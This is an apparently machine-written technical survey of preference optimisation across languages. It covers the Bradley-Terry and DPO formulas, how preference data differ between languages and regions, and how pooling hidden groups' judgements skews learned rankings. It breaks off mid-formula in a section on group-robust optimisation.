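# Preference optimisation across languages: distribution shift, transfer of gains, and the effect of adding languages

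## How preference optimisation works, and what changes with the language

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model. It follows pre-training on a large body of text and, usually, supervised fine-tuning on written examples of good answers. People, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like it. The two main approaches are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both rely on judgements about which answer is better, unlike reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where a program verifies a sum or runs a piece of code.

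Most of these comparisons are of English text, but people use the finished models in many other languages. How well judgements about text in one language help speakers of another depends partly on the languages and partly on the training method. Most of the experiments use open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the figures may not hold for those systems.

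### From a preference pair to a reward

The unit of data is the preference pair: a prompt $x$ with two responses, one chosen ($y_c$) and one rejected ($y_r$). A pair records an order and no quantities. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such orders into numbers. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, the reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge picking one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

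$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a predicted probability of 0.5 of being preferred. For the response with the higher reward, this probability rises to 0.73 when the gap is 1 and 0.88 when it is 2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

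That paper used Atari games and simulated robots, not language. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. They could also call a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or decline to compare, which removed the pair. One neural network learned a reward that predicted their choices, while another learned to collect that reward. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which there was no obvious formula.

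For text, the reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choices, on a negative logarithmic scale:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

The loss falls as the model scores chosen responses further above rejected ones. Only the difference between the scores affects the loss, which is important when there are several languages. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same preferences and the same best policy. A reward model could therefore score every Danish answer three points below its English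 counterpart and still work for training in Danish, as long as it ranks the Danish answers correctly. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, base their multilingual method on this result. They expect a reward model trained on English preferences to suffice wherever it ranks consistently within a language.

Comparing responses to the same prompt no longer corrects for the three-point gap between languages when the two responses are in different languages. The gap then decides which response is preferred, and the model learns to answer Danish users in English.

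### From the reward to the model

With a reward model in hand, RLHF tunes the policy, $\pi_\theta$, to produce responses that score well without moving too far from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from which tuning starts:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\, y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\, d_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

Here $d_\theta(x,y)$ is the response's log-ratio, $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is positive if tuning has made the response more likely. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising this divergence. The reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can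 collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, add that the text also loses coherence without the penalty.

The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The reference model's probability remains in the formula as a multiplier, so the penalty can preserve bad behaviour in other languages as well as good behaviour in English. Suppose the reference model answers Korean prompts in English 99 times out of 100. For the tuned model to use Korean half the time, the reward for Korean answers must be 0.46 higher than for English ones at $\beta = 0.1$, and 2.3 higher at $\beta = 0.5$.

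### The step to DPO

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. They solved the last equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, d^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $d^*$ is the log-ratio for the best policy, $\pi^*$. The researchers then put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. The term with $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels between the two responses. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with no separate reward model and no sampling:

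$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, d_\theta(x,y_c) - \beta\, d_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, and their difference is the reward margin.

An example with $\beta = 0.1$ shows the scale of these quantities. Before tuning, the model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −52. After some training, these are −48 and −55. The chosen response has gained 2, for an implicit reward of 0.2, and the rejected one has lost 3, for an implicit reward of −0.3. The margin is 0.5, so the modelled probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$ and the loss is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$. At the start, the margin was 0, the probability 0.5 and the loss 0.69. The pair's weight in the gradient, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, has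 also dropped from 0.5 to 0.38. A pair whose rejected response still has the higher implicit reward has a weight above 0.5.

The margin measures how much the policy has changed relative to the reference model, so it started at zero in the example even though the model already favoured the chosen response. The margin can also grow without the chosen response becoming more likely. If the two log-probabilities had fallen to −51 and −58, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss would be the same. The DPO loss in a language can therefore fall while the model becomes less likely to write the good answer.

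### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

Standard DPO is offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of pairs created before training starts. RLHF is online, because the policy generates new responses throughout training and the reward model scores them. For years the usual RLHF algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an additional network to estimate expected reward. Two simpler methods do without that network.

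- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to RLHF, samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces each by the amount its reward exceeds the average of the others.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as its baseline.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the two methods differ in practice mainly in where the KL penalty enters and whether the algorithm clips large updates. Because both methods compare responses to the same prompt, a reward model that scores a whole language lower does no harm here either, provided all the responses are in that language.

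Whether training is online is a separate matter from who wrote the responses. Zhang and colleagues generate 64 responses to each prompt with the model being tuned and score them with a reward model. They use the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a response about two standard deviations below the mean score as the rejected one, then run ordinary DPO. Their data are on-policy because the responses come from the model being tuned, but the training is offline, so the responses become less representative of the model's output as it changes. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, ran DPO offline on pairs that two other models had written, so those data were off-policy.

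The choice between offline and online training matters in practice for a language with few resources. Offline training needs judged pairs in that language, while online training needs only prompts but relies on the reward model at every step.

### Four things that can change with the language

When training moves from English to Turkish, the prompts, responses, label quality and preferences may all change. Researchers often call all of these changes "distribution shift", although they enter the formulas at different points.

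| What changes | Reward-model loss | RLHF objective | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | $x$ in the training pairs | $x$ in the average; new prompts need no labels | $x$ in the training pairs; a language without pairs has no term of its own |
| Responses | $y_c$ and $y_r$ | $y$ drawn from $\pi_\theta$, which $r_\phi$ must score | both log-ratios, possibly on text the policy would never write |
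| Label quality | which response counts as $y_c$; an error flips the sign inside $\sigma$ | indirect, through $r_\phi$ | the same flip, directly in the policy's loss |
| Preferences | the $r^*$ behind the labels | $r_\phi$ stands for another group's $r^*$ | the implicit reward fits another group's $r^*$ |

The effects of changing the language of prompts and of responses are the easiest to separate by experiment. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested an English reward model on texts with pairs of summaries, machine-translating the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The reward model picked the better summary 72.3% of the time in English, 70.3% with only the prompts translated, 65.7% with only the responses translated and 64.4% with both translated. Translating the responses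 therefore reduced accuracy more than translating the prompts, and responses are what the reward model scores in RLHF. Some of the loss may come from the translation itself, which can blur the difference between summaries that the human label recorded.

DPO does not train a separate reward model, but its implicit reward can also be inaccurate on unfamiliar data, perhaps more so than an explicit reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using English-only tests on models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the implicit reward was less accurate, by 3% on average and 7% at most. The researchers did not test whether a change of language has the same effect.

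Label quality depends on how often the wrong response is marked as better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Random errors shrink the reward gap between responses without reversing it, so training in a language with noisy labels is weaker but still favours the preferred response. For example, if 90% of speakers truly prefer one answer and a fifth of the labels are flipped, the data show a preference of 74%, and the fitted reward gap falls from 2.2 to about 1.0.

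Systematic errors are more troublesome because the model learns them. A label can come to reflect something other than general quality, as in the data of Dang and colleagues. Each non-English pair contained one response machine-translated from English and one generated directly by a stronger multilingual model. The translated response lost 91% of the time. The researchers wanted this because it steers the model away from the stilted style of translations, but a model could also fit most of the labels by recognising translated text, regardless of what the answers said.

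The last kind, preference shift, differs from the others in that the labels are correct and people disagree. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, give each language its own preference distribution and write the reward-model and DPO losses separately for each. With a single pooled loss, the model can fail to learn either group's preference. Suppose 90% of one group prefers answer A, 90% of an equally large group prefers answer B, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes the groups. The best-fitting reward gap between A and B is then zero. If the groups write in different languages, the prompt does distinguish them, and a large enough network can learn both preferences. But when Spanish speakers in Mexico and Spain type the same question, the prompt doesn't show which country they are from.

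Preference shift looks just like label noise in pooled data. Distinguishing them requires several judgements of the same pair from each group, because noise shows up as disagreement within a group and preference shift as disagreement between groups.

### When languages arrive one after another

Papers on changing preferences often use the word "non-stationary", which strictly means changing over time. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) write the reward as $r(x,y,t)$, where $t$ is the date of the judgement, and observe that DPO and RLHF both assume a reward that does not depend on $t$. Opinions on a news event, for example, may change over time. Turkish and German preferences differ by language rather than by date, so a model trained on both at once learns from a fixed mixture.

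When developers add languages or regions in stages, training becomes non-stationary even if nobody's preferences change. If stage 1 uses German pairs and stage 2 uses Turkish ones, for example, the data that the model learns from change with $t$. Son and colleagues give old judgements less weight, which makes sense when those judgements are out of date, but the German pairs are as valid after stage 2 as before.

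In sequential DPO, as Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, each stage uses the model from the previous stage as its reference. Suppose the worked example is a German pair, with log-probabilities of −48 and −55 at the end of stage 1. These values become the reference for stage 2, so the pair's margin starts that stage at zero. If Turkish training then shifts the log-probabilities to −49 and −53, the German margin measured from the original model drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The stage 2 loss doesn't reflect this drop because it contains no German pairs. Bhandari and colleagues therefore train with the moving reference but evaluate every stage against the original model.

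### Gains, losses and how to measure them

Cross-lingual transfer is a change in a model's behaviour in one language caused by training in another. It can be good or bad. Negative interference is a loss of performance in one language caused by training on others at the same time. Forgetting is the loss of previously learned behaviour caused by later training.

Bhandari and colleagues showed that later training does not always cause forgetting, though they varied the training objective in English rather than the language. They tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model first for harmlessness and then for helpfulness. On one dataset, the harmlessness margin fell from 0.93 to 0.71 in the second stage, which is partial forgetting. On another, with a much stronger safety signal, the margin rose from 14.1 to 16.9.

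Negative interference is hard to establish because adding languages can also reduce the data for each one. In the DPO runs of Dang and colleagues, the English win rate fell from 52.0% with English data alone to 44.5% with 23 languages. But the total stayed at 50,000 prompts, so the number of English prompts fell to roughly 2,200. With 10,000 prompts per language, the English win rate was 57.5%. The earlier drop may be due as much to the smaller amount of English data as to the other languages.

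The win rate, one of three measures that recur in this research, is the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers one model's response to another's. Its meaning depends on how ties are counted. After DPO on English data alone, the model of Dang and colleagues won 43.3% of comparisons with its untuned version across 23 languages, lost 40.6% and tied the rest. That is a small gain, even though the win rate is below 50%. Zhang and colleagues count a tie as half a win, which would make the same result 51.4%. The win rate also depends on the judge. Zhang and colleagues used two judges, and their tuned 3-billion-parameter model had a win rate in Danish of 61.0% with one and 49.3% with the other.

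The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, so lower is better. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly, as does one whose replies in a weak language make no sense, so the rate should be reported with a measure of usefulness. Averages over languages can also hide low scores in individual languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) re-examined harmlessness scores, where higher is better, for several models from 2022 and 2023. Vicuna, an open chat model, averaged 69.3 over ten languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2, but its lowest score was 62.6, compared with 70.1 for PaLM-2.

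Language consistency is the share of responses written in the language of the prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) runs a language-identification program on each line of a response and passes the response only if every line is in the right language. Llama 3 70B Instruct passed on 100% of English prompts, 31% of German ones and none of the Korean ones. Llama 3.1 averaged 99% over 15 languages. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) measures language consistency by token, by line and by whole response, and the choice affects which errors a test can catch. A check on the whole response can miss a stray English paragraph, while a check on individual characters finds an English word in an Arabic sentence but not in a German one, because English and German share an alphabet.

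## How preferences and preference data differ between languages and regions

Preference judgements can differ between two languages because their speakers prefer different answers, or because researchers built the comparison pairs differently. A model should follow real differences in preference, but differences caused by machine translation or the choice of candidate answers are artefacts. Most datasets mix the two. The clearest evidence about people's preferences comes from showing the same answers to participants in several countries.

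### The same answers in five countries

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people before building a preference dataset called Community Alignment. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each national population on age, gender, education and region. Participants saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast or for advice on buying electronics for a child, and picked one of four answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers chose the other three by hand to express different values, with two leaning in opposite directions and one balanced. Professional translators produced the French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi versions, and half of the Indian participants used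 the English version.

Most of the answer sets varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. When a user writes about struggling with a loss, for example, a traditional answer might offer the comfort of faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time. The second dimension runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance.

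Each choice scored 0, 0.5 or 1 along its dimension, and a participant's position was the average of their scores over prompts. The distributions of these positions looked similar in all five countries, with a peak near the balanced answer and a wide spread around it. On everyday prompts, the two dimensions explained a good deal of the variation within each country but little of the variation between countries.

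*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that two dimensions explain about 71% of the variance between societies in the World Values Survey. That percentage describes differences between national averages, not between individuals. For example, if 60% of people in one country and 40% in an equally large one prefer the traditional answer to a prompt, nationality accounts for only 4% of the variance in individual choices, even though the traditional-secular dimension accounts for the whole difference between the two countries. Even that 4% matters for preference optimisation, because the majority preference reverses. The best-fitting reward gap is 0.41 in each country, but it favours the traditional answer in only one of them.

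The averages in the five-country survey were also close, so the dimensions mostly did not produce such reversals. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that subject matter explains the contrast. The World Values Survey asks about God, abortion and national pride, while their prompts were about ordinary tasks.

The design may also have hidden some differences. The researchers did not translate a few prompts that made little sense abroad, such as one about the SAT, an American university entrance test, and countries may differ most on prompts like these. The main analysis also leaves out every case where a participant chose the default Llama answer. Participants did so 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The 26-point gap between the United States and India could reflect values, since the default answer usually leaned secular-rational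 or towards self-expression, but it could also reflect taste in style or the effects of translation.

### Questions on which countries differ more

Opinion surveys find more variation between countries. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models and measured how closely each model's answers matched those of 50,116 respondents in 30 countries. Depending on the model, country of residence alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variance in individuals' match scores. This was about as much as, or more than, 15 social characteristics combined, including education, income and religion. Reweighting the national samples to give them the same social make-up hardly reduced the gaps between countries.

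Most of the variance still lay within countries, and country explained much less of it for most models on 21 questions about abstract personal values. Wightman and colleagues think that answers to practical questions may reflect a country's political climate and media. Their scores measure distance from a model, so they show only indirectly how people differ from one another, because two people can be equally far from a model in opposite directions.

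In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used 144 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 66 countries and regions. They asked eight models what percentage of answers each option should receive, then scored how closely these distributions matched the real ones, with 1 as a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States but 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar.

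Asking questions in a country's own language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons across ten countries. For China, the average score over the eight models rose from 0.812 to 0.837. Telling the models in English to answer as a person from China had almost the same effect, at 0.836, and doing both gave 0.859. The language of a prompt therefore gives models some information about whose opinions apply, and naming the country gives them further information. An earlier study of Anthropic's Claude, which used a different method to measure the model's opinions, found no benefit from translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish.

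People's opinions in a survey can differ from the responses they prefer. Someone with firm views on abortion may still want a neutral answer from a chatbot. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) collected data closer to what preference optimisation uses. Native speakers rated nine models' answers to 3,490 questions about culture, mainly Chinese, Arab and Japanese, covering topics such as etiquette, everyday customs and proverbs. They scored the answers from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness.

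The raters largely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.84 and 0.92 for the three cultures. Choices on everyday prompts vary much more, probably because many questions about local custom have an answer that most locals accept. However, there were only a few raters, and no outsiders rated the same answers, so the figures do not measure how much judgements differ between cultures.

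Guo and colleagues also tested what such judgements add to training by using DPO to tune four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on their own pairs and on three general-purpose sets. UltraFeedback and OpenOrca were translations of English data with synthetic judgements. The third set used human judgements from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The Chinese sets had roughly 1,100 to 2,000 pairs each. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to new questions on Chinese culture from 1 to 10.

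| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.49 | 7.29 | 3.78 | 3.53 |
| UltraFeedback, translated | 6.38 | 7.55 | 4.16 | 3.31 |
| OpenOrca, translated | 6.26 | 7.43 | 3.26 | 3.48 |
| HelpSteer3, human judgements | 6.13 | 7.00 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| CARE, human judgements on culture | 6.90 | 7.61 | 4.89 | 3.61 |

General-purpose pairs lowered the score in eight of twelve runs, while CARE's culture-specific pairs raised it for all four models. Fluent Chinese speakers had judged the HelpSteer3 pairs, yet three of the four models got worse with them. Using fluent judges was evidently not enough, and the subject of the questions seems to have mattered more. The comparison favours CARE, because the test questions came from the same collection as its training data. CARE's advantage also varied by language. For Llama in Arabic,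 translated UltraFeedback pairs scored 3.88 and CARE pairs 3.87.

### One language, several regions

Preferences can differ considerably among speakers of the same language, including English. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations that 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, held with 21 models on subjects they chose. The participants rated up to four answers to each opening prompt on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

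Model rankings depended on where the raters came from. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. These shifts are only rough indications of regional taste, because rankings from random groups of 100 people were also very noisy and people in different places raised different topics. For instance, Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

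Holding the prompt fixed gives a better test. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of almost identical prompts from different people, including one around the question "Does God exist?" with seven religious and seven non-religious participants, whose ratings differed. Disagreement within one country was also large. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when shown beside three others.

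A spelling, a currency or a place name in a prompt may reveal the user's region, but a question about God usually contains no such clue. Which answers a reward model learns to score highly therefore depends on who labelled the data. The mix of annotators varies greatly between datasets. In the general English part of HelpSteer3, 57% of annotators were in the United States, 17% in the United Kingdom and under 3% in India.

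The non-English part of HelpSteer3 combines regions in a similar way. Its Chinese prompts include both simplified and traditional characters, and its annotators include people in mainland China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Wang and colleagues give annotators' locations only for this part as a whole, not for each language, so readers cannot tell whether a Spanish label is more likely to come from Spain or Argentina. CARE has a single category for Arab culture, although Arabic speakers live in many countries.

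### What English-centred tuning did in early chat models

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) examined how tuning affects different groups of users. It compared 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models before and after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The models are now old, but separating the training stages remains useful because later studies often test only finished models.

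The researchers tested English dialects with transcripts of a game in which one player gives clues to a secret word. The model had to guess the word from conversations between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers. The untuned models did about equally badly on all three dialects, with a gap of around one percentage point. Tuning improved the guesses for every dialect but widened the gap to as much as 17.1 points. Most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning. In one Mistral model, that stage raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Preference tuning then changed little, although in one case it significantly raised accuracy further for American English alone.

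After tuning on English preference pairs, reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested and never fell significantly. On a second task, extracting an answer from a passage, results depended on the supervised fine-tuning data. Tülu 2 improved in most languages, but about 13% of its supervised data was not in English, even though it is nominally an English model. Zephyr, whose supervised data was 99.9% English, got worse in six of the nine languages. These results are therefore weak evidence that English preference pairs help other languages, since the non-English text in the supervised data is a simpler explanation.

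Ryan and colleagues found that tuning moved models' answers to 245 survey questions closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria. They also gave the Starling reward model questions about different countries, and it rated 99.4% of the other countries more negatively than the United States. The language model tuned with it did not show this bias. A skewed reward model may do little harm if training rarely touches on the subject, so its scores need checking against the tuned model's behaviour.

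Later models show a similar tilt in opinions. In the European survey, the ten models, from American, French and Chinese companies, were on average closest to respondents in Sweden and furthest from those in Bulgaria. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had 21 models answer their everyday prompts in English, and nearly all the answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, while only 41% of participants' own scores lay in the same range. Both studies tested finished models, so their results don't show how much of the tilt comes from preference tuning and how much from earlier training.

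### How multilingual pairs are made

Preference data differs between languages partly because different people judge the pairs. The methods for producing pairs in a new language also affect the prompts, the responses and the meaning of the label.

The simplest way to get preference data in other languages is to translate English pairs. Okapi, a 2023 project by Lai and colleagues, was an early attempt. English speakers wrote the prompts, and the responses are in translationese, the stilted style of translated text. The label records which response was better in English, so it may be wrong if the translation damaged the better one. Dang and colleagues point out that multilingual models without any preference tuning later outperformed Okapi's, and they suspect translation artefacts. But the models compared had different base models, so the comparison cannot show how much of Okapi's weakness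 came from translation. Dang and colleagues also note that repeatedly translating the same pairs reduces variety.

A second approach is to have several models write the responses. Dang and colleagues did this for the pairs in which the translated answer lost 91% of the time. They machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 other languages. The translated answers came from Cohere's Command and the direct ones from its Command R+, and a reward model chose between them.

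Always picking the untranslated answer therefore matches the reward model's choice about as often as a capable judge does. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the reward model 87.3% of the time on average, judging answers from the same two models to a different set of prompts. The translated answers also came from the weaker model, so the 91% figure doesn't separate the effect of translation from that of answer quality. The label also means different things in different languages. Neither English answer was translated, so an English pair compares only the two models, while a Turkish pair also compares translated text with untranslated text.

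Using many models does not guarantee varied answers either. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that in 60% to 80% of cases, four samples from a model included no traditional answer or no survival-oriented answer. Annotators who would have preferred the missing kind of answer could not choose it, so the data did not record their preference. Some models' answers leaned more towards traditional and survival values in Hindi than in English. The options can therefore differ between languages even when the method is the same, and a difference in labels does not necessarily mean that people disagree.

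To see how much this affects training, the researchers had GPT-4o label pairs of answers to PRISM's prompts according to each of the four values in turn. They then tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on these pairs. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the tuned models barely moved towards the intended value, and their win rates stayed close to chance. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, and training on those raised the win rates to roughly 70–90%. Because GPT-4o both labelled the data and scored the results, the experiment shows what models can learn from the pairs but doesn't test whether people would like the results.

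Developers can also sample responses from the policy itself. This on-policy data avoids the style of other models, but developers still need a way to decide which response is better. A common solution is to select responses in other languages by comparing them with the model's English answer. *CM-Align* (2025) criticises this because some of the English answers are themselves poor, which makes the labels noisy, so its method selects the English references first. Even a good English answer can be the wrong standard where customs differ. If a user in Japan asks how to thank a host, the response closest to the English answer may be the less suitable one. The label then carries an English preference into the Japanese data, even though the model itself generated every response in Japanese.

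Human judgements avoid this dependence on English answers, but collecting and cleaning them can introduce other differences. HelpSteer3 contains 8,063 multilingual pairs in 13 languages, with responses from 17 models. Chinese accounts for 30% of the pairs and Indonesian for 2%, or about 170 pairs. Scale AI recruited the annotators for the English and programming parts, and a different company, Translated, recruited those for the multilingual part.

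Scale AI's annotators most often called one response "better", while the other company's multilingual judgements clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses more alike. Neither explanation involves a difference in taste between language communities. The researchers also told the multilingual annotators to penalise answers in the wrong language, so a reward model trained on these labels partly learns to favour answers in the right language.

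The high agreement in the finished dataset is partly a result of filtering. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This removes careless errors, but it also removes real disagreement. If annotators in Spain and Mexico had opposite preferences, the procedure would discard the smaller group's judgements or the whole pair.

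Community Alignment keeps each person's choices instead. It contains 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries as the survey. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Where people in several countries judged the same answers, this provides the repeated judgements needed to tell label noise from preference shift. But the dataset covers only English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, which all have many speakers. Many other languages have almost no good preference data, as Dang and colleagues noted in 2024, so developers depend on translation or on models' judgements.

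## Training on preferences that shift

Suppose 80% of group A and 30% of group B prefer response 1 to response 2, and group A supplies 90% of the data. If nothing in the prompt reveals the group, reward modelling and DPO both fit the pooled share, which is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%. The best-fitting reward gap is the log-odds of that share, log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. This gap is slightly too small for group A, whose log-odds are 1.39, and has the wrong sign for group B, whose log-odds are −0.85.

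The average loss barely shows the problem. Pooling raises A's loss from 0.50 to 0.51 and B's from 0.61 to 1.06 compared with fitting each group separately, but the average over all the data rises only from 0.51 to 0.56. Tuning then exaggerates the majority's preference. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds of response 1 by about 59,000. A policy that wrote the two responses equally often before tuning would almost never write response 2 afterwards, even though a quarter of the judgements favoured it.

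If the groups write in different languages, a large enough model can instead learn a gap of 1.39 in one language and −0.85 in the other, so the two groups' preferences don't conflict in the loss. Any remaining problems come from shared parameters, because an update for A's language can also change the rewards in B's, or from scarce data, because B has only a ninth as many pairs as A.

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) observed the effect of pooling as training progressed. They turned survey questions on global issues into synthetic dialogues, with opinions in the same proportions as in the United States, Pakistan or South Africa. They trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B, which are small, old models. Under DPO, the reward margin rose on pairs that favoured the most common opinion, but it was negative and kept falling on pairs that favoured the least common one.

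### Rankings that depend on the alternatives

Hidden groups cause a further problem when there are three or more possible responses. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model trained on pooled judgements ranks responses by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers it to another response. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any set of rewards.

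The Borda count can differ from the average reward because it does not account for the strength of each judge's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms a few.

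Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that DPO ranks responses in the same way, so its results depend on which alternatives the dataset contains. In one of their examples, two equally large groups assign these rewards:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

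Response 2 has the highest average reward. Responses 1 and 2 are almost tied when compared directly, but response 1 beats response 3 in 57% of comparisons, while response 2 beats it in only 52%. DPO's ranking therefore depends on how often response 3 is sampled. DPO ranks response 2 first when response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but ranks response 1 first when it makes up 4%. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't correct this.

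Since the candidate responses often differ between languages, two communities with exactly the same mix of opinions could end up with different learned rankings.

Shirali and colleagues also proved that anonymous judgements cannot reveal the average reward. Knowing which pairs of judgements came from the same person allows an approximate correction to DPO. If every group judges every pair of responses, there is a loss that converges on the best policy for the average reward, but it uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. No loss that converges on this policy can use the other pairs, so using all the data requires separate reward models. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes another option from Chidambaram and colleagues, which is to replace two-way comparisons with richer feedback, such as judgements over three responses. This can help separate hidden groups.

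Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each response, so that a wide spread can reveal hidden disagreement. They tested this on data that combined judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, not on languages or regions.

### Protecting the worst-served group

When developers know which group each judgement came from, they can train for the group with the highest loss instead of the average. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use the objective

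$$\min_\theta \max_g \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_g),$$

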